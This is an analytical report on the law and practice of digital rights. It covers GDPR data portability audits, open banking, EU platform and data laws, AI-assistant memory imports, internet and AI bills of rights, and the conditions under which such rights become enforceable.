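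The person must also have "provided" the data. The music service holds the playlists she made, a record of every song she has played, and a guess about her tastes and age based on both. The EU data protection regulators' *Guidelines on the right to data portability* (Article 29 Working Party, 2016) interpret "provided" broadly, to include the listening record as well as the playlists. The guess falls outside the right because the company created it. *Data Portability between Online Services* (Syrmoudis, Mager and colleagues, 2021) gives the usual justification, that inferences are the company's own intellectual work. The new service could make its own guess from the listening record if it could read the file.

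Article 20 of the GDPR requires a service to release a user's data but does not require another service to accept it. Under the recitals, companies have no duty to adopt compatible systems, so if two services never build a connection, a direct transfer is not feasible and neither has broken the law.

### What companies sent

On 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR began to apply, the computer scientists Wong and Henderson started emailing data portability requests to 230 organisations that held data about one of them. By late August, 172 had completed the request, including 32 that said they held little more than an email address (Wong and Henderson, 2019, *The Right to Data Portability in Practice*). Half of the 172 took 19 days or longer. Another 33 organisations never answered.

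In response to portability requests, some companies sent clearly labelled spreadsheets, while one bank sent scans of paper tables that it had probably printed from a computer. Four organisations said this was the first portability request they had received.

In 2020, Syrmoudis and colleagues applied a stricter test to 182 services, including the most visited websites in Germany. They sent each a portability request and checked whether the reply was on time, in a suitable format and complete. They could judge completeness because they knew what they had typed into their own accounts. 135 services exported data on time, almost the same share as in 2018, but only 52 (29%) met all three criteria. Another 20 confused the request with one for access, an older right that does not require a reusable format.

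*A Longitudinal Analysis of Corporate Data Portability Practices Across Industries* (Syrmoudis, Mager and Grossklags, 2024) followed 129 services for three years and found little change in compliance, which suggests that companies did not simply need longer to adapt. The share that fully complied was 31% in 2020, 29% in 2021 and 33% in 2022. Only 20 services complied every year, and more than half never did. Entertainment and travel companies did worst. The sample is not representative, since it consists of popular sites and services that the researchers used themselves, and more than a third of the companies were German. These limitations probably do not hide a general improvement.

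One likely reason for the lack of progress is that regulators have rarely enforced the right. The researchers found only two fines for breaching Article 20 in the six years after it took effect.

The audits also contradicted economists' prediction that a market leader would export as little as possible and smaller competitors would welcome data from its customers. In 2020 the more popular services exported more kinds of data and offered more ways to import it, though they were not significantly more likely to comply fully. The three-year study found fairly weak statistical evidence that popular services complied better, and no significant link between popularity and import options. Syrmoudis and colleagues suggest that large services can be generous because so few competitors can use the files. Small services may also collect less data.

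### What people know about the right

Most people who could use the right to data portability have not heard of it. *Data Portability*, from the Bavarian research institute bidt, describes a November 2019 survey of 246 people. Fewer than a third had heard of data portability, compared with 89% for the right to have data erased. Most respondents were young and highly educated, so the general public probably knew less. *Data Portability between Online Services*, by Luzsa, Mayr and colleagues, reports that about a quarter of people knew of the right in a representative German survey of 995 people in 2020.

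In a 2019 EU survey cited by Syrmoudis and colleagues, the share of people who said they had used the right to data portability ranged from 6% to 19% across countries. This seems high, given how few Germans recognised the right a year later. Some respondents may have been thinking of other ways to download their data, or of keeping their phone number.

There is demand for easier switching. A quarter of the 995 Germans surveyed wanted to leave a service but had not done so. Their main obstacles were the possible loss of contacts, data and content, little experience of switching, and not knowing the alternatives. *The Right to Data Portability* (Kuebler-Wachendorff, Luzsa and colleagues, 2021) reports a smaller survey, mostly of students, in which 66% of participants said that being unable to take their data with them played a major part. But when asked about specific obstacles, people who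 wanted to leave a service most often said they did not know of a comparable one.

Better portability would help people keep their photos and playlists when they leave a service. It would do much less to help them keep their contacts, because exporting a list of 200 friends does not move those friends to the new service.

### Why phone numbers move and playlists don't

In 2020, Syrmoudis and colleagues found that 146 of the 190 services they checked could not import any data. None of the 190 directly offered to import the file another service sends in reply to a portability request. In the three-year study, only three of 137 services improved their import options.

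An import tool costs money to build and can stop working when the other service changes the layout of its files. A small music service that wanted customers from ten competitors would have to maintain ten converters. Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Twitter founded the Data Transfer Project in 2018 so that each company would need to connect only once, but few companies had joined by 2024. Soundiiz, a French company, sells a tool that moves playlists between music services.

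Regulators set a fixed procedure for moving a mobile phone number to a new operator. In Britain, a customer texts the word PAC to 65075, and the old operator sends back a code almost at once. The customer gives the code to the new operator, which moves the number by the next working day. UK open banking also has a fixed procedure. In 2017 the competition regulator ordered the country's nine largest banks to build interfaces to a common standard, so that an app with the customer's permission can read an account or start a payment.

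| | What moves | Who sets the format | Who has to act | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile numbers | The number | National numbering rules | The old operator releases the number and the new one completes the move | India: over a billion requests between 2011 and 2024 |
| UK open banking | Account data and payment instructions | A common standard | The bank, when the customer gives an app permission | 13.3 million active users in March 2025 |
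| GDPR, Article 20 | Data the person provided | Each company, within broad limits | The old service only | 6% to 19% of people by country, in 2019, by their own account |

The figures measure different things, since one person can move a phone number several times, and an active user of open banking may only have linked a budgeting app. Most people who use open banking keep their bank. A separate British scheme, launched in 2013, moves a current account to a new bank within seven working days, and about a million customers use it in a typical year.

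No company has to build an app that receives open banking data, but many have, because one connection design works for all the big banks. This suggests that a reliable common format may matter more than forcing companies to accept data. Companies sometimes accept data without a rule. Almost all the fitness apps in the 2020 audit could import it, apparently because their makers wanted it.

Phone networks are also connected to each other, so someone who changes operator can still call all their friends, and the friends don't need to do anything. The British account scheme works similarly by forwarding payments that other people send to the old account. A common file format would not connect social networks in this way. A person who leaves one with a perfect copy of their posts usually can't message the people who stayed.

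### Attempts at repair

The EU's Digital Markets Act goes further than Article 20 for the largest platforms, which it calls gatekeepers. Since March 2024 the first gatekeepers, including Google, Apple, Meta and TikTok's owner ByteDance, have had to give users free tools for moving their data, with continuous access in real time. The data includes records of users' activity as well as what they typed in, and users can authorise another company to collect it directly. The European Commission can fine a gatekeeper up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, but its first two fines, against Apple and Meta in April 2025, concerned other duties.

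The same Act requires Meta to let other messaging services connect to WhatsApp if they ask. Someone could then leave WhatsApp and still write to people who use it, which goes some way towards what phone networks already allow. Two little-known apps, BirdyChat and Haiket, were the first to sign up, in late 2025. Users on both sides must be in Europe, and WhatsApp users must opt in.

The EU's Data Act has applied since September 2025 and covers connected products, such as cars and smart appliances. A car's owner can have the manufacturer send the car's data to an independent garage, but gatekeepers may not receive data this way. The Act also lets cloud customers switch providers after at most two months' notice, and providers must stop charging for the move by January 2027. Most of the Act's beneficiaries will probably be businesses. The Digital Omnibus, which the EU is still negotiating, would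 relax some of the cloud rules.

*Data Portability Revisited* (Fenwick, Fertik and colleagues, 2025) argues that these laws still mainly serve the companies that hold data. It proposes keeping data in a secure personal space that the individual controls and that services would come to, so people would no longer have to move their data. One of the four authors co-founded a personal data company, and the paper was written before the Data Act applied. The proposal would also need services to work with the personal space, so companies would still have to be persuaded to connect.

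In October 2024, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) completed an open banking rule that would have required banks to share customers' data with other companies at the customer's request, starting with the largest banks in April 2026. Banks sued, and the agency decided under new leadership to reconsider the rule. In October 2025 a federal court suspended the compliance dates, according to the CFPB's *Personal financial data rights*. The rule remains on the books but is not operating in practice, according to Cozen O'Connor's *Section 1033 Compliance Date* (2026).

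The agency asked for comments on who can request data on a customer's behalf, whether banks may charge for it, and the risks to security and privacy. Fees may matter most to customers, because a free budgeting app might not survive if it had to pay the bank for each balance check. By early August 2026 the agency had sent a new proposal to the White House for review without publishing its contents, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB sends new section 1033 open banking proposal to OIRA for review* (2026). Americans can still link their accounts to apps under private arrangements, but the rule does not guarantee it.

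Utah Legislature's *Utah Digital Choice Act* (2025) requires social media companies to let users in Utah share their posts, connections and reactions with other services through an open protocol, a public technical standard that anyone can use for free. Companies do not have to share inferences they have made about users. The act passed the state's House by 64 votes to one, according to the Ash Center at Harvard, and took effect on 1 July 2026. It assigns enforcement to the state's consumer protection division "within existing budget allocations", with fines of up to $2,500 per violation. These fines are small for a large platform, unless the division counts each affected user as a separate violation.

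The Utah Legislature has already amended the law, effective July 2027. *Data Sharing Amendments* (2026) gives platforms five business days to provide a copy of someone's data, lets users move only part of it, and does not require any company to receive data. Open banking shows that portability can still work if the platforms settle on one protocol. But each company can choose its own, so a small competitor might again have to build several converters.

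### Moving between AI assistants

A long history with an AI assistant can also make it harder to switch, because a person who moves to a competitor has to explain their job, family and preferred style of answer again. ChatGPT users can download their conversations, but for some time competitors offered few ways to use the file.

In October 2025 Anthropic introduced a way to bring memories from ChatGPT or Gemini into Claude. The user asks the old assistant to write out what it remembers and pastes the answer into the new one. Google added tools for importing memories and chat histories to Gemini in March 2026. No law required either company to do this, but both stood to gain users from competitors. They didn't need a common format, because a language model can read ordinary text. The same ability could make imports easier for other kinds of service.

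The transfer depends on the old assistant's summary, which may leave things out or get them wrong. The user also has to reconnect her email and calendar. If a company refused to hand over the data, it is unclear how much Article 20 would help, because it covers only data the user provided. That includes her messages, but a note that she "gets anxious before deadlines" looks like an inference. The Digital Markets Act can cover virtual assistants, but the Commission's first list of designated services included none.

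### Other people's data

A person's messages, photos and contacts are also data about other people. Article 20 says that portability must not harm the rights of others, but a strict reading would leave little to move. Bird & Bird's *Data portability guidance* notes that regulators' guidelines favour the person who asks, and call for companies to provide data even if it also concerns others, such as the friends in a social media account. The new company is not allowed to use the friends' details for its own purposes, but the friends have no practical way to check and may not know that their details have moved.

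The best-known case of third parties misusing data from an app interface involved an ordinary Facebook interface rather than a portability right. About 270,000 people installed a personality quiz that also collected data about their friends, which gave the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica information on as many as 87 million people. An interface that gives third parties access to a user's connections needs safeguards against similar misuse.

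Utah's amendments require a user's consent before a platform shares their personal data as part of someone else's connections. This protects friends' privacy but makes the transfer less useful. If 50 of a user's 200 friends consent, she can transfer only a quarter of her connections. Legislators cannot fully protect both her friends' privacy and her ability to move her network, because the information that makes a social network hard to leave is largely about other people.

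Careless companies can also send data to the wrong person. One reply to Wong and Henderson contained other customers' data. In the 2020 audit, 31 of the 135 services that exported data asked for no proof of identity, and most of these just replied to the email. Anyone who broke into a person's email account could have collected years of their data from these services. This risk justifies proper identity checks, which the more popular services were more likely to carry out, but not abandoning the right.

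### Does portability favour large companies?

Peter Swire and Yianni Lagos argued in 2013, before the GDPR, that a portability right would burden small companies. Google can spread the cost of an export tool over billions of users, but a start-up has to spread it over a few thousand. Less popular services do comply less, which fits this argument, though large companies may also comply better because regulators watch them more closely.

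Portability might also help large companies attract data. In an economic model that Syrmoudis and colleagues discuss, people share more data with a dominant service if they believe they can take it with them later, which strengthens the service if they never leave. The audits did not test this, and there is little evidence that Article 20 has moved customers toward or away from large services, which is what one would expect if few people use it.

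The Digital Markets Act spares small companies by imposing its stronger portability duties only on gatekeepers. Under Article 20 of the GDPR, a start-up still has much the same duty to export its customers' data as Google does. Syrmoudis and colleagues suggest varying the duty with a company's turnover, so that small companies could spend the money they save on import tools.

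## What became of the internet and AI bills of rights?

Most internet and AI bills of rights never gained legal force. Researchers have collected more than 300 charters of digital rights. The best-known one to become a full statute is Brazil's Marco Civil da Internet, passed in 2014. The White House's 2022 AI bill of rights led to binding rules for federal agencies, but a new administration replaced them about a year after they appeared. The first international treaty on AI had 21 signatories in October 2026 and was not yet in force.

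Internet and AI bills of rights list many rights at once, unlike proposals for a single right such as data portability or the right to an explanation. A long list is easy to support because its drafters can agree on privacy and free expression without settling which company owes what to whom.

### Hundreds of charters

In *Towards Digital Constitutionalism* (2015), Gill, Redeker and Gasser compared thirty attempts to write an internet bill of rights between 1999 and 2015. These included statements by campaign groups, official positions of intergovernmental organisations, and bills that a parliament had yet to pass. The researchers thought that principles once "radically aspirational" were starting to become law.

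*Towards an Internet constitution*, a chapter in a 2022 book by the legal scholar Edoardo Celeste, summarises the trends found in internet bills of rights. Over time, the documents became more formal, addressed companies more and governments less, dealt with narrower subjects, and covered a country or region instead of the whole world. Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about American surveillance also changed their content.

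The thirty were only a selection. Celeste lists 172 such documents from 1986 to 2016 that scholars had mentioned, and a web search brought his total to almost 200. Redeker, Palladino and colleagues (2024), in *Digital Bills of Rights*, coded 321 from 1992 to 2023, ranging in length from under a page to 386 pages. The difference between the totals doesn't measure growth, because the two studies used different definitions.

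Most of the texts come from civil society groups, which cannot make law, but they are often written in the style of laws, with numbered articles and phrases such as "everyone has the right to". Italy's 2015 Declaration of Internet Rights has a preamble and 14 articles, including rights to internet access and online education. A commission chaired by the legal scholar Stefano Rodotà wrote it, the public commented on a draft online for five months, and the lower house of parliament endorsed the result. The endorsement did not make it a statute, so Italians without internet access could not sue under it.

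Rodotà knew this, and regarded written rights as a means of winning real ones. He also liked the legend of the miller at Sanssouci, who answered Frederick the Great's threat to seize his mill by reminding him that there was a high court in Berlin. "Who is the king and where are the judges today?" Rodotà asked about the internet. The Italian declaration did not settle his questions about who must uphold these rights and what remedy people have when they are violated.

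Governments have written charters of the same kind. Spain's government published its Charter of Digital Rights in July 2021. It covers AI and neurotechnology and includes a right to ask for human review of automated decisions, but it has no legal force of its own. In December 2022 the presidents of the European Parliament, the Council and the Commission signed a European declaration on digital rights and principles. It is not binding either, so someone who thinks a company has ignored it has to find a law that requires the same thing. The declaration probably matters less than the Spanish charter, because much of it repeats protections that the GDPR and other EU laws already provided.

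According to Celeste, the legal scholar Kinfe Micheal Yilma argued in 2017 that such charters risk rights inflation when the real problem is enforcing the rights people already have. Yilma also thought that so many uncoordinated texts weaken one another, and that developing countries may not accept a list written mostly in the West. The Italian scholar Gaetano Azzariti sees the number of charters as an advantage. He thinks one global document would be a form of "constitutional colonialism", while many local ones can persuade and influence each other. *Reimagining Digital Constitutionalism* defends the movement more modestly, as a gradual and "fundamentally hortatory" conversation about rights. That is a fair description of most of the texts, and it means they don't protect anyone directly.

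### Brazil's Marco Civil

Brazil's law began in 2007, when campaigners who opposed a harsh cybercrime bill argued that the country should first set out internet users' civil rights. The Ministry of Justice and a law school in Rio de Janeiro ran an online consultation on the idea in 2009 and 2010, and the government sent a bill to Congress in 2011. It stalled there until Snowden's documents revealed that the United States had spied on President Dilma Rousseff. She asked Congress to treat the bill as urgent and signed it in April 2014.

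The Marco Civil protects privacy and free expression online and requires network operators to treat all traffic equally. Unlike the charters, it specifies who must uphold these rights. A company that breaks the rules on handling personal data and communications can face a fine of up to 10% of its Brazilian revenue or a suspension of those activities. The law also imposes duties that few campaigners would have put in a bill of rights, such as requiring internet providers to keep their customers' connection records for a year and app companies to keep access records for six months.

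Judges applied the Marco Civil in ways its supporters had not wanted. In December 2015 a judge in São Paulo state ordered phone companies to block WhatsApp for 48 hours because it had not handed over data in a criminal case. About 100 million Brazilians used the app. An appeal court lifted the block after roughly half a day, but other judges ordered two more in 2016. The blocks cut off users the law was supposed to protect, and lawyers disputed whether it allowed a judge to shut down a whole service.

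The rule on equal treatment had less effect than its wording suggests. Brazilian phone companies kept selling plans on which WhatsApp did not count towards the data limit, which made it hard for a new messaging app to compete. In 2017 the competition authority closed a complaint about these plans without penalising anyone.

In June 2025 Brazil's Supreme Court overturned part of the Marco Civil. Article 19 had made platforms liable for most of their users' posts only if they ignored a court order to remove them, so that companies would not delete lawful posts out of caution. The judges held, by eight votes to three, that this gave victims of illegal content too little protection. For many kinds of illegal post, a platform can now be liable if it ignores a complaint from the victim. The Marco Civil has been enforced and then cut back, while the Italian and Spanish charters have not needed cutting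 back because they aren't binding.

Nigeria's National Assembly approved a similar bill, the Digital Rights and Freedom Bill, but the president declined to sign it in 2019.

### The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights

On 4 October 2022 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the president, published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. It contains five principles:

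1. safe and effective systems, which developers test before use and monitor afterwards;
2. protection from discrimination by algorithms;
3. data privacy, including a say in how others use one's data;
4. notice that an automated system is in use, and an explanation of how it contributed to a result;
5. a human alternative, so that people can opt out where appropriate and reach someone who can fix a problem.

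Most of the document explains how to put the principles into practice, with examples of harm from hiring, housing, health care and policing. But a legal notice at the front states that the Blueprint is non-binding, is not US government policy and does not change the meaning of any existing law. Suppose a landlord's screening software confuses a tenant with someone who has a criminal record. The tenant could quote the fourth and fifth principles to the landlord, who could ignore them. Any legal claim would depend on older laws, such as the Fair Credit Reporting Act.

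The Blueprint did influence how the government behaved. In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI that told the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies, to set minimum practices for systems affecting people's rights or safety. The order listed several of these practices, citing the Blueprint and a risk management guide from the government's standards institute as their sources. The budget office issued the rules in March 2024. Agencies had to comply by 1 December, obtain an extension or a waiver, or stop using the system. The White House said air passengers would be able to refuse face recognition at security checks without losing their place in the queue.

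These rules bound agencies, not private companies. People could not sue under them because the executive order stated that it created no enforceable rights. Compliance depended on each agency's managers and the budget office.

President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, seven weeks after the deadline. Three days later he ordered the budget office to revise the rules, and in April it replaced them with new ones that kept parts of the old ones. The White House also took the Blueprint off its website, though the National Archives keeps a copy.

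| Blueprint principle | Rules of March 2024 | Rules of April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe and effective systems | Impact assessment, testing and monitoring | Kept |
| Protection from discrimination | Look for discrimination and reduce it | No separate duty, but the assessment covers civil rights |
| Data privacy | Assess the quality of the data | Assess data quality and effects on privacy |
| Notice and explanation | Tell people when AI contributed to a decision against them | No separate duty |
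| Human alternative | Human review and appeal, and an opt-out where practicable | Human review and appeal where appropriate, but no opt-out |

The Trump administration rejected Biden's approach to AI but kept testing and appeals, which suggests that these were the least partisan parts of the list. The opt-out, the part closest to a right to a human decision, lasted only as long as the 2024 rules. Congress had put none of this into a statute, so one memo from the White House budget office was enough to change it.

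### AI bills of rights in the states

State legislators borrowed the title, with little success. A bill in New York, reintroduced in 2025, would enact a "New York artificial intelligence bill of rights" giving residents much the same protections as the Blueprint, including a right to deal with a human instead of an automated system. Unlike the Blueprint, the bill would impose legal duties on companies and let the state's attorney general seek penalties from those that broke them. It has not become law.

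Florida Governor Ron DeSantis proposed an AI bill of rights in December 2025, and the state Senate passed it by a wide margin the following March. The House did not vote on it before the regular session ended that month. Many Republicans preferred to leave AI regulation to the federal government, and President Trump had signed an order in December telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws.

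The Florida bill listed a right to know whether one is talking to a person or a machine and a right for parents to control their children's use of AI, but it stated that the list did not create any new rights. The parts with practical effect were elsewhere in the bill, such as a rule requiring a parent's consent before a child could open a companion chatbot account.

Colorado's AI act of 2024, which wasn't labeled a bill of rights, came closer than any other state law to the Blueprint's fifth principle.

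### The Council of Europe's treaty

The Council of Europe, the 46-country organisation behind the European Court of Human Rights, has gone beyond declarations by writing a treaty. Its Framework Convention on AI opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories by late October 2026, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Canada. Signing signals support but does not bind a country to carry out the treaty. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026.

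To take effect, the treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe, and then a wait of at least three months. The EU is not a member, so its ratification does not count towards the three. No EU country has signed separately, so the most likely candidates are the 15 other members that have signed, such as Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. Even if four suitable governments had ratified on 24 October, the treaty would not have taken effect until February 2027. The Council of Europe nevertheless describes it in a leaflet as "a global framework in place".

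The text, published by the Council of Europe (2024), contains more machinery than any of the charters. Governments must:

- give people enough information to contest decisions that AI systems made or substantially informed;
- provide an effective way to complain to an authority;
- set up independent oversight with the powers and money to do its job;
- consider whether to ban uses that are incompatible with human rights.

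Governments need not apply the treaty to activities that protect national security, and it does not cover national defence. It also excludes most research on systems that are not yet available for use.

The treaty fully covers public authorities and companies acting for them. For all other companies, a government must "address risks and impacts", either by applying the treaty's principles to them directly or by taking "other appropriate measures", and it must declare which. Norway chose the first option and Ukraine the second. The EU will apply the principles to companies through its AI Act, so ratification adds little for the woman in Lyon whose bank refused her a loan. She would still have to wait until December 2027 for the Act's rules on high-risk systems.

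*Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (Stoyanova, 2025), a study of the published drafts, found that negotiators gradually lowered the level of protection, partly by deciding to regulate companies only indirectly. The drafting sessions were confidential, so it is hard to tell which governments were responsible. A committee of the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly (PACE) also regretted that the draft did not cover companies and public bodies equally.

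The choice of a framework convention made weak duties more likely. An earlier feasibility study had listed this type of treaty as one option, alongside an ordinary convention with more concrete duties. The study's listed advantages of a framework convention included avoiding detailed rules that might be premature and making countries more willing to join. The treaty has signatures from four continents, but despite its broad wording, few governments have ratified it so far.

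According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report (2024), the treaty is meant to help countries apply their existing human rights obligations to AI without creating new rights, and a government may decide that its current laws are enough. The treaty has no court to hear complaints. Governments report to a conference of the parties within two years of joining and settle disputes by negotiation.

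Stoyanova does not think broad wording necessarily weakens the obligations. The European Court of Human Rights already uses other treaties when it interprets the European Convention on Human Rights, so it could use this one to decide what the right to privacy requires of a government that relies on AI. This is the derivative approach again, and it may be the treaty's best chance of helping individuals, because the court can already order a state to pay compensation.

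### Do charters supply the wording of later laws?

Defenders of charters can argue that declarations can become statutes, as happened in Brazil. In 2009 the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee, a body of officials, companies, academics and campaigners, adopted ten principles for the internet. The sixth called for network neutrality, with operators favouring some traffic only for technical and ethical reasons. Under the seventh, action against unlawful conduct should target the people responsible, not the means of access. The committee could not impose either principle on phone companies.

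Five years later, Article 9 of the Marco Civil required operators to treat data equally, with exceptions for technical needs and emergency services. Article 18 freed internet providers from civil liability for what other people post. The resemblance to the charter is unlikely to be a coincidence, because Article 9 also requires the president to consult the committee before setting the exceptions. But the charter may not have been necessary, since Chile passed a law on equal treatment of internet traffic in 2010 without a general bill of rights.

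The Blueprint's influence is even easier to trace, since Biden's order named it as a source, but it led to rules for agencies rather than a statute. A 2023 Connecticut law asked a working group for recommendations on a state AI bill of rights based on the Blueprint, but this gave residents no rights they could claim.

Declarations also take wording from existing law. Article 8 of the Italian declaration says that no judicial or administrative decision with a significant effect on someone may rest solely on automated processing that profiles their personality. The French data protection law had a similar rule in 1978, 37 years earlier. Both the declaration and the GDPR of 2016 repeated older law, though a reader who compared only those two might credit the declaration with the idea.

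## Why did some rights become enforceable and others not?

The table shows which of the five stages each of twelve rights and charters had reached by early December 2026. The last column gives the period from an early proposal to the first year in which someone could get a remedy.

| Right | Furthest stage | Duty-bearer | Enforcer | Years to a remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right to be forgotten (EU) | Used | Search engines and other organisations that hold the data | Data protection authorities, courts | 4 (2010–2014) |
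| Reasons for refusing credit (US) | Enforced | Lenders | Federal and state officials, courts | 2 (1974–1976) |
| Human decision (EU) | Enforced | Organisations that automate decisions | Data protection authorities, courts | 4 (1974–1978, in France) |
| Explanation (EU) | Enforced | Organisations that automate decisions | Data protection authorities, courts | 3 (2016–2019) |
| Data portability (EU) | Enforced, rarely | Organisations that hold the data | Data protection authorities, courts | 6 (2012–2018) |
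| Privacy (US) | Enforced | Advertisers and publishers | Courts | 13 (1890–1903) |
| Protection from genetic discrimination (US) | Enforced | Employers and health insurers | EEOC, courts | 14 (1995–2009) |
| Neural data | Enforced once in Chile, enforceable in four US states | Companies that record it | Chilean courts, US state officials | 6 (2017–2023, in Chile) |
| Marco Civil (Brazil) | Enforced | Network operators, app companies | Courts and regulators | 7 (2007–2014) |
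| Human review (Colorado) | Enacted | Companies that use the software | Attorney general | Due in January 2027 |
| Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights (US) | Declared | None | None | None |
| Cognitive liberty | None | Depends on the version | None | None since 1999 |

Several of these dates are debatable, and a legal remedy can go unused for a long time. French law restricted automated decisions in 1978, but the clearest penalties for breaking such a rule came in 2021. The count for the right to an explanation stops in 2019, when an Austrian court ruled in CK's favor, but she was still waiting for her explanation more than five years later. Only the right to be forgotten has clearly reached the last stage.

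### A precise duty and someone to carry it out

A judge can order a company to do something only after working out what the law requires of it. This is probably why legislatures have passed rules on mental privacy but none on free will, although the same campaigners proposed rights to both. There is also some evidence from human rights law. In *Organizational Rights in Times of Crisis*, the Berkeley law professor Linos cites her research with Tom Pegram, which found that precise international templates influenced national human rights practice more than flexible ones did.

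A precise duty limits what a company can argue once a case has begun, but it does little to get a case started. Article 20 of the GDPR, on data portability, is precise enough to specify what kind of file the customer should get, but regulators have rarely fined anyone for breaching it. The test for delisting is much vaguer, since people can argue at length about whether an old news story is still relevant, yet people use that right in large numbers.

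Colorado's new act is precise about what human review requires but vague about how far a company must go to provide it. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), a reviewer must have training and the authority to override the decision, consider the available primary evidence, and not simply default to the software's output. But a company owes this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

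Every right in the table that a court or regulator has enforced has an identifiable duty-bearer, partly because a right without one would not count as enforceable. Proposals are more telling before they become law. Warren and Brandeis named the publisher from the start, while most versions of cognitive liberty have no specified duty-bearer. But Bublitz and Merkel's proposed crime has an identifiable offender, and it has not become law either.

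Two companies can also divide the work so that neither has the whole duty, as SCHUFA and its customers did. Colorado's act imposes separate duties on the software's developer and the company that uses it. A rejected applicant can ask the lender what kinds of data the software used and where the data came from, but the lender has to disclose only what the developer has supplied. The developer must supply what the lender reasonably needs, but can withhold trade secrets.

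### An older law to build on

Existing law helped most of the rights that moved quickly, including the right to be forgotten and the American protections for neural data.

Article 22 of the GDPR is the main evidence on the other side, since courts and regulators hardly applied its predecessors for decades. Relying on an older law also requires judges who are willing to extend it, and New York's judges were unwilling when Abigail Roberson sued.

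If older law already covered the problem, the new right may have added little. Girardi's case is therefore a quick success for neurorights only if Chile's constitutional amendment affected the outcome, which is doubtful.

### A funded regulator, or the power to sue

A right that only one office can enforce depends on that office's staff and priorities. Colorado's legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the new act's first budget year, assuming the work would take an extra 0.4 of a full-time post, or two days a week. The act covers automated decisions about jobs, loans, housing, education and public benefits across the state.

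European data protection authorities' budgets have grown substantially, but this has not obviously led to more enforcement. noyb's *Data Protection Day* (2025) calculates that 1.3% of the cases before EU authorities between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine. The share was 6.84% in Slovakia and 0.03% in the Netherlands, where the authority's budget had risen by 62% in four years without a significant increase in fines. According to Agence Europe, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties reported that the authorities' combined budget had doubled since 2016, to more than €320 million in 2022, and that a lack of resources did not seem to explain weak enforcement.

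Money may still matter despite these figures. The GDPR gave regulators much more to do after 2016, so even a doubled budget may be too small. noyb also has a stake, since it files many of the complaints. A case that ends without a fine may still have helped the person who complained. The EDPB's *Decision 1262* (2024), for example, records that a portability complaint handled by Ireland ended in an amicable settlement. The Irish campaigners objected that 83% of the cross-border complaints Ireland received ended this way, although European guidelines advise against settling with repeat offenders or when many people are affected.

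noyb points out that Spain's regulator received 15,128 complaints in 2022 and issued 378 fines, while Spanish drivers got 3.7 million speeding tickets. The comparison is a little unfair, because a camera catches drivers without anyone having to complain. No equivalent exists for a misleading explanation, though a regulator could prove that a company ignored a request almost as easily as a speeding offence.

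People who can sue to enforce a right don't have to wait for a slow regulator. Illinois's biometric privacy law is the obvious success. It sets damages of at least $1,000 whatever the person lost, and lawyers can combine thousands of claims into one. The GDPR also lets people sue, but someone who never received an explanation of an automated decision has usually lost very little that a court could put a price on.

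In the EU, the rights to have a link removed from search results (delisting), to a human reviewer, to an explanation and to a copy of one's data (data portability) are all backed by the same regulators, maximum fines and power to sue. Yet delisting became popular within weeks, while most people have never heard of data portability. Enforcement powers cannot explain that difference. More likely reasons are that one company handles most searches, that it put up a simple form, and that people could see at once whether the request had worked.

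### Organisations that bring cases

Unions and campaign groups can keep a case going when an individual would give up, as they did for the Uber drivers. By noyb's own calculation, its litigation led to €1.69 billion of the €4.29 billion in GDPR fines imposed up to 2023. Nearly all of that came from two cases against Meta, so the figure is better evidence that a group can get a large company fined than that it can help rejected borrowers.

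The most systematic evidence about organisations comes from constitutional law. In *Do Constitutional Rights Make a Difference?*, Chilton and Versteeg (2016) tested whether governments respect six political rights more once the constitution contains them. In a 2020 book they extended the work to other rights, using data from countries around the world over several decades on whether each constitution contained a right and how far the government respected it.

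Chilton and Versteeg make three kinds of comparison in the book that Linos reviewed. They compare countries that have a right with countries that don't, and they compare countries before and after adopting it. They also line up countries by the year of adoption and check whether the government's behaviour changed afterwards compared with other countries, while controlling for other differences. The first comparison has the problem that countries with liberal constitutions may have treated people well anyway. The third only partly solves this, because a government may adopt a right just when it was about to change its behaviour for other reasons.

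Freedom of religion and the rights to form unions and political parties made governments behave better, while individual rights, such as freedom from torture, mostly did not. Chilton and Versteeg call the first kind organisational rights. Churches, unions and parties give their members benefits that outsiders don't get, so people join and keep paying, and the organisation can then defend the right it depends on. Torture victims have no such organisation. Groups like Amnesty International campaign for them, but supporters get little in return for their money.

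*How Constitutional Rights Matter* compares a constitutional right to a speed bump, which slows a government down without stopping it, and argues that this effect does not necessarily depend on democracy or independent courts. Linos looked at the early months of the pandemic as a further test and found signs that governments had cut back religious and union rights somewhat less than free movement or schooling. She cautioned that it was too early to tell which restrictions would last. The test was also lopsided because many of the restrictions were meant to keep people at home.

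Most technology rights are individual rights in this sense. People with credit scores, for example, are not organised as a group. Under the theory, these rights should therefore do badly unless an existing organisation takes them up, and the record partly fits. Couriers, who have unions, got an EU directive that requires a human to decide whether to close their accounts, while loan applicants, who have no union, got the right to ask for human intervention after the decision.

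But the study concerns constitutions and governments, while technology rights mostly come from ordinary statutes that bind companies. Linos points out that constitutional rights are usually vaguer than other rules. She also notes a rival explanation, that rights work because courts and police enforce them. This fits the Uber case better, because the drivers' organisations won by persuading a court to impose penalties, and strikes and protests played little part.

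Two of the best-known cases fit the theory badly. noyb gives its supporters no private benefit, so it resembles Amnesty more than a union, yet it has won very large fines. A statute with a penalty of up to 4% of turnover may let a small group do what otherwise takes a mass membership. The right to be forgotten needed almost no organisation once it existed, because hundreds of thousands of people could use it on their own.

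### What compliance costs

Companies fight hardest against rights that are expensive to honour. Removing a link from searches for one name costs Google little, while Colorado's 2024 AI act would have required companies to run a risk management programme and assess each high-risk system every year. After industry criticism and a federal lawsuit, the attorney general said he would not enforce the act while its replacement was pending, according to Lowenstein Sandler (2026). The replacement dropped both requirements.

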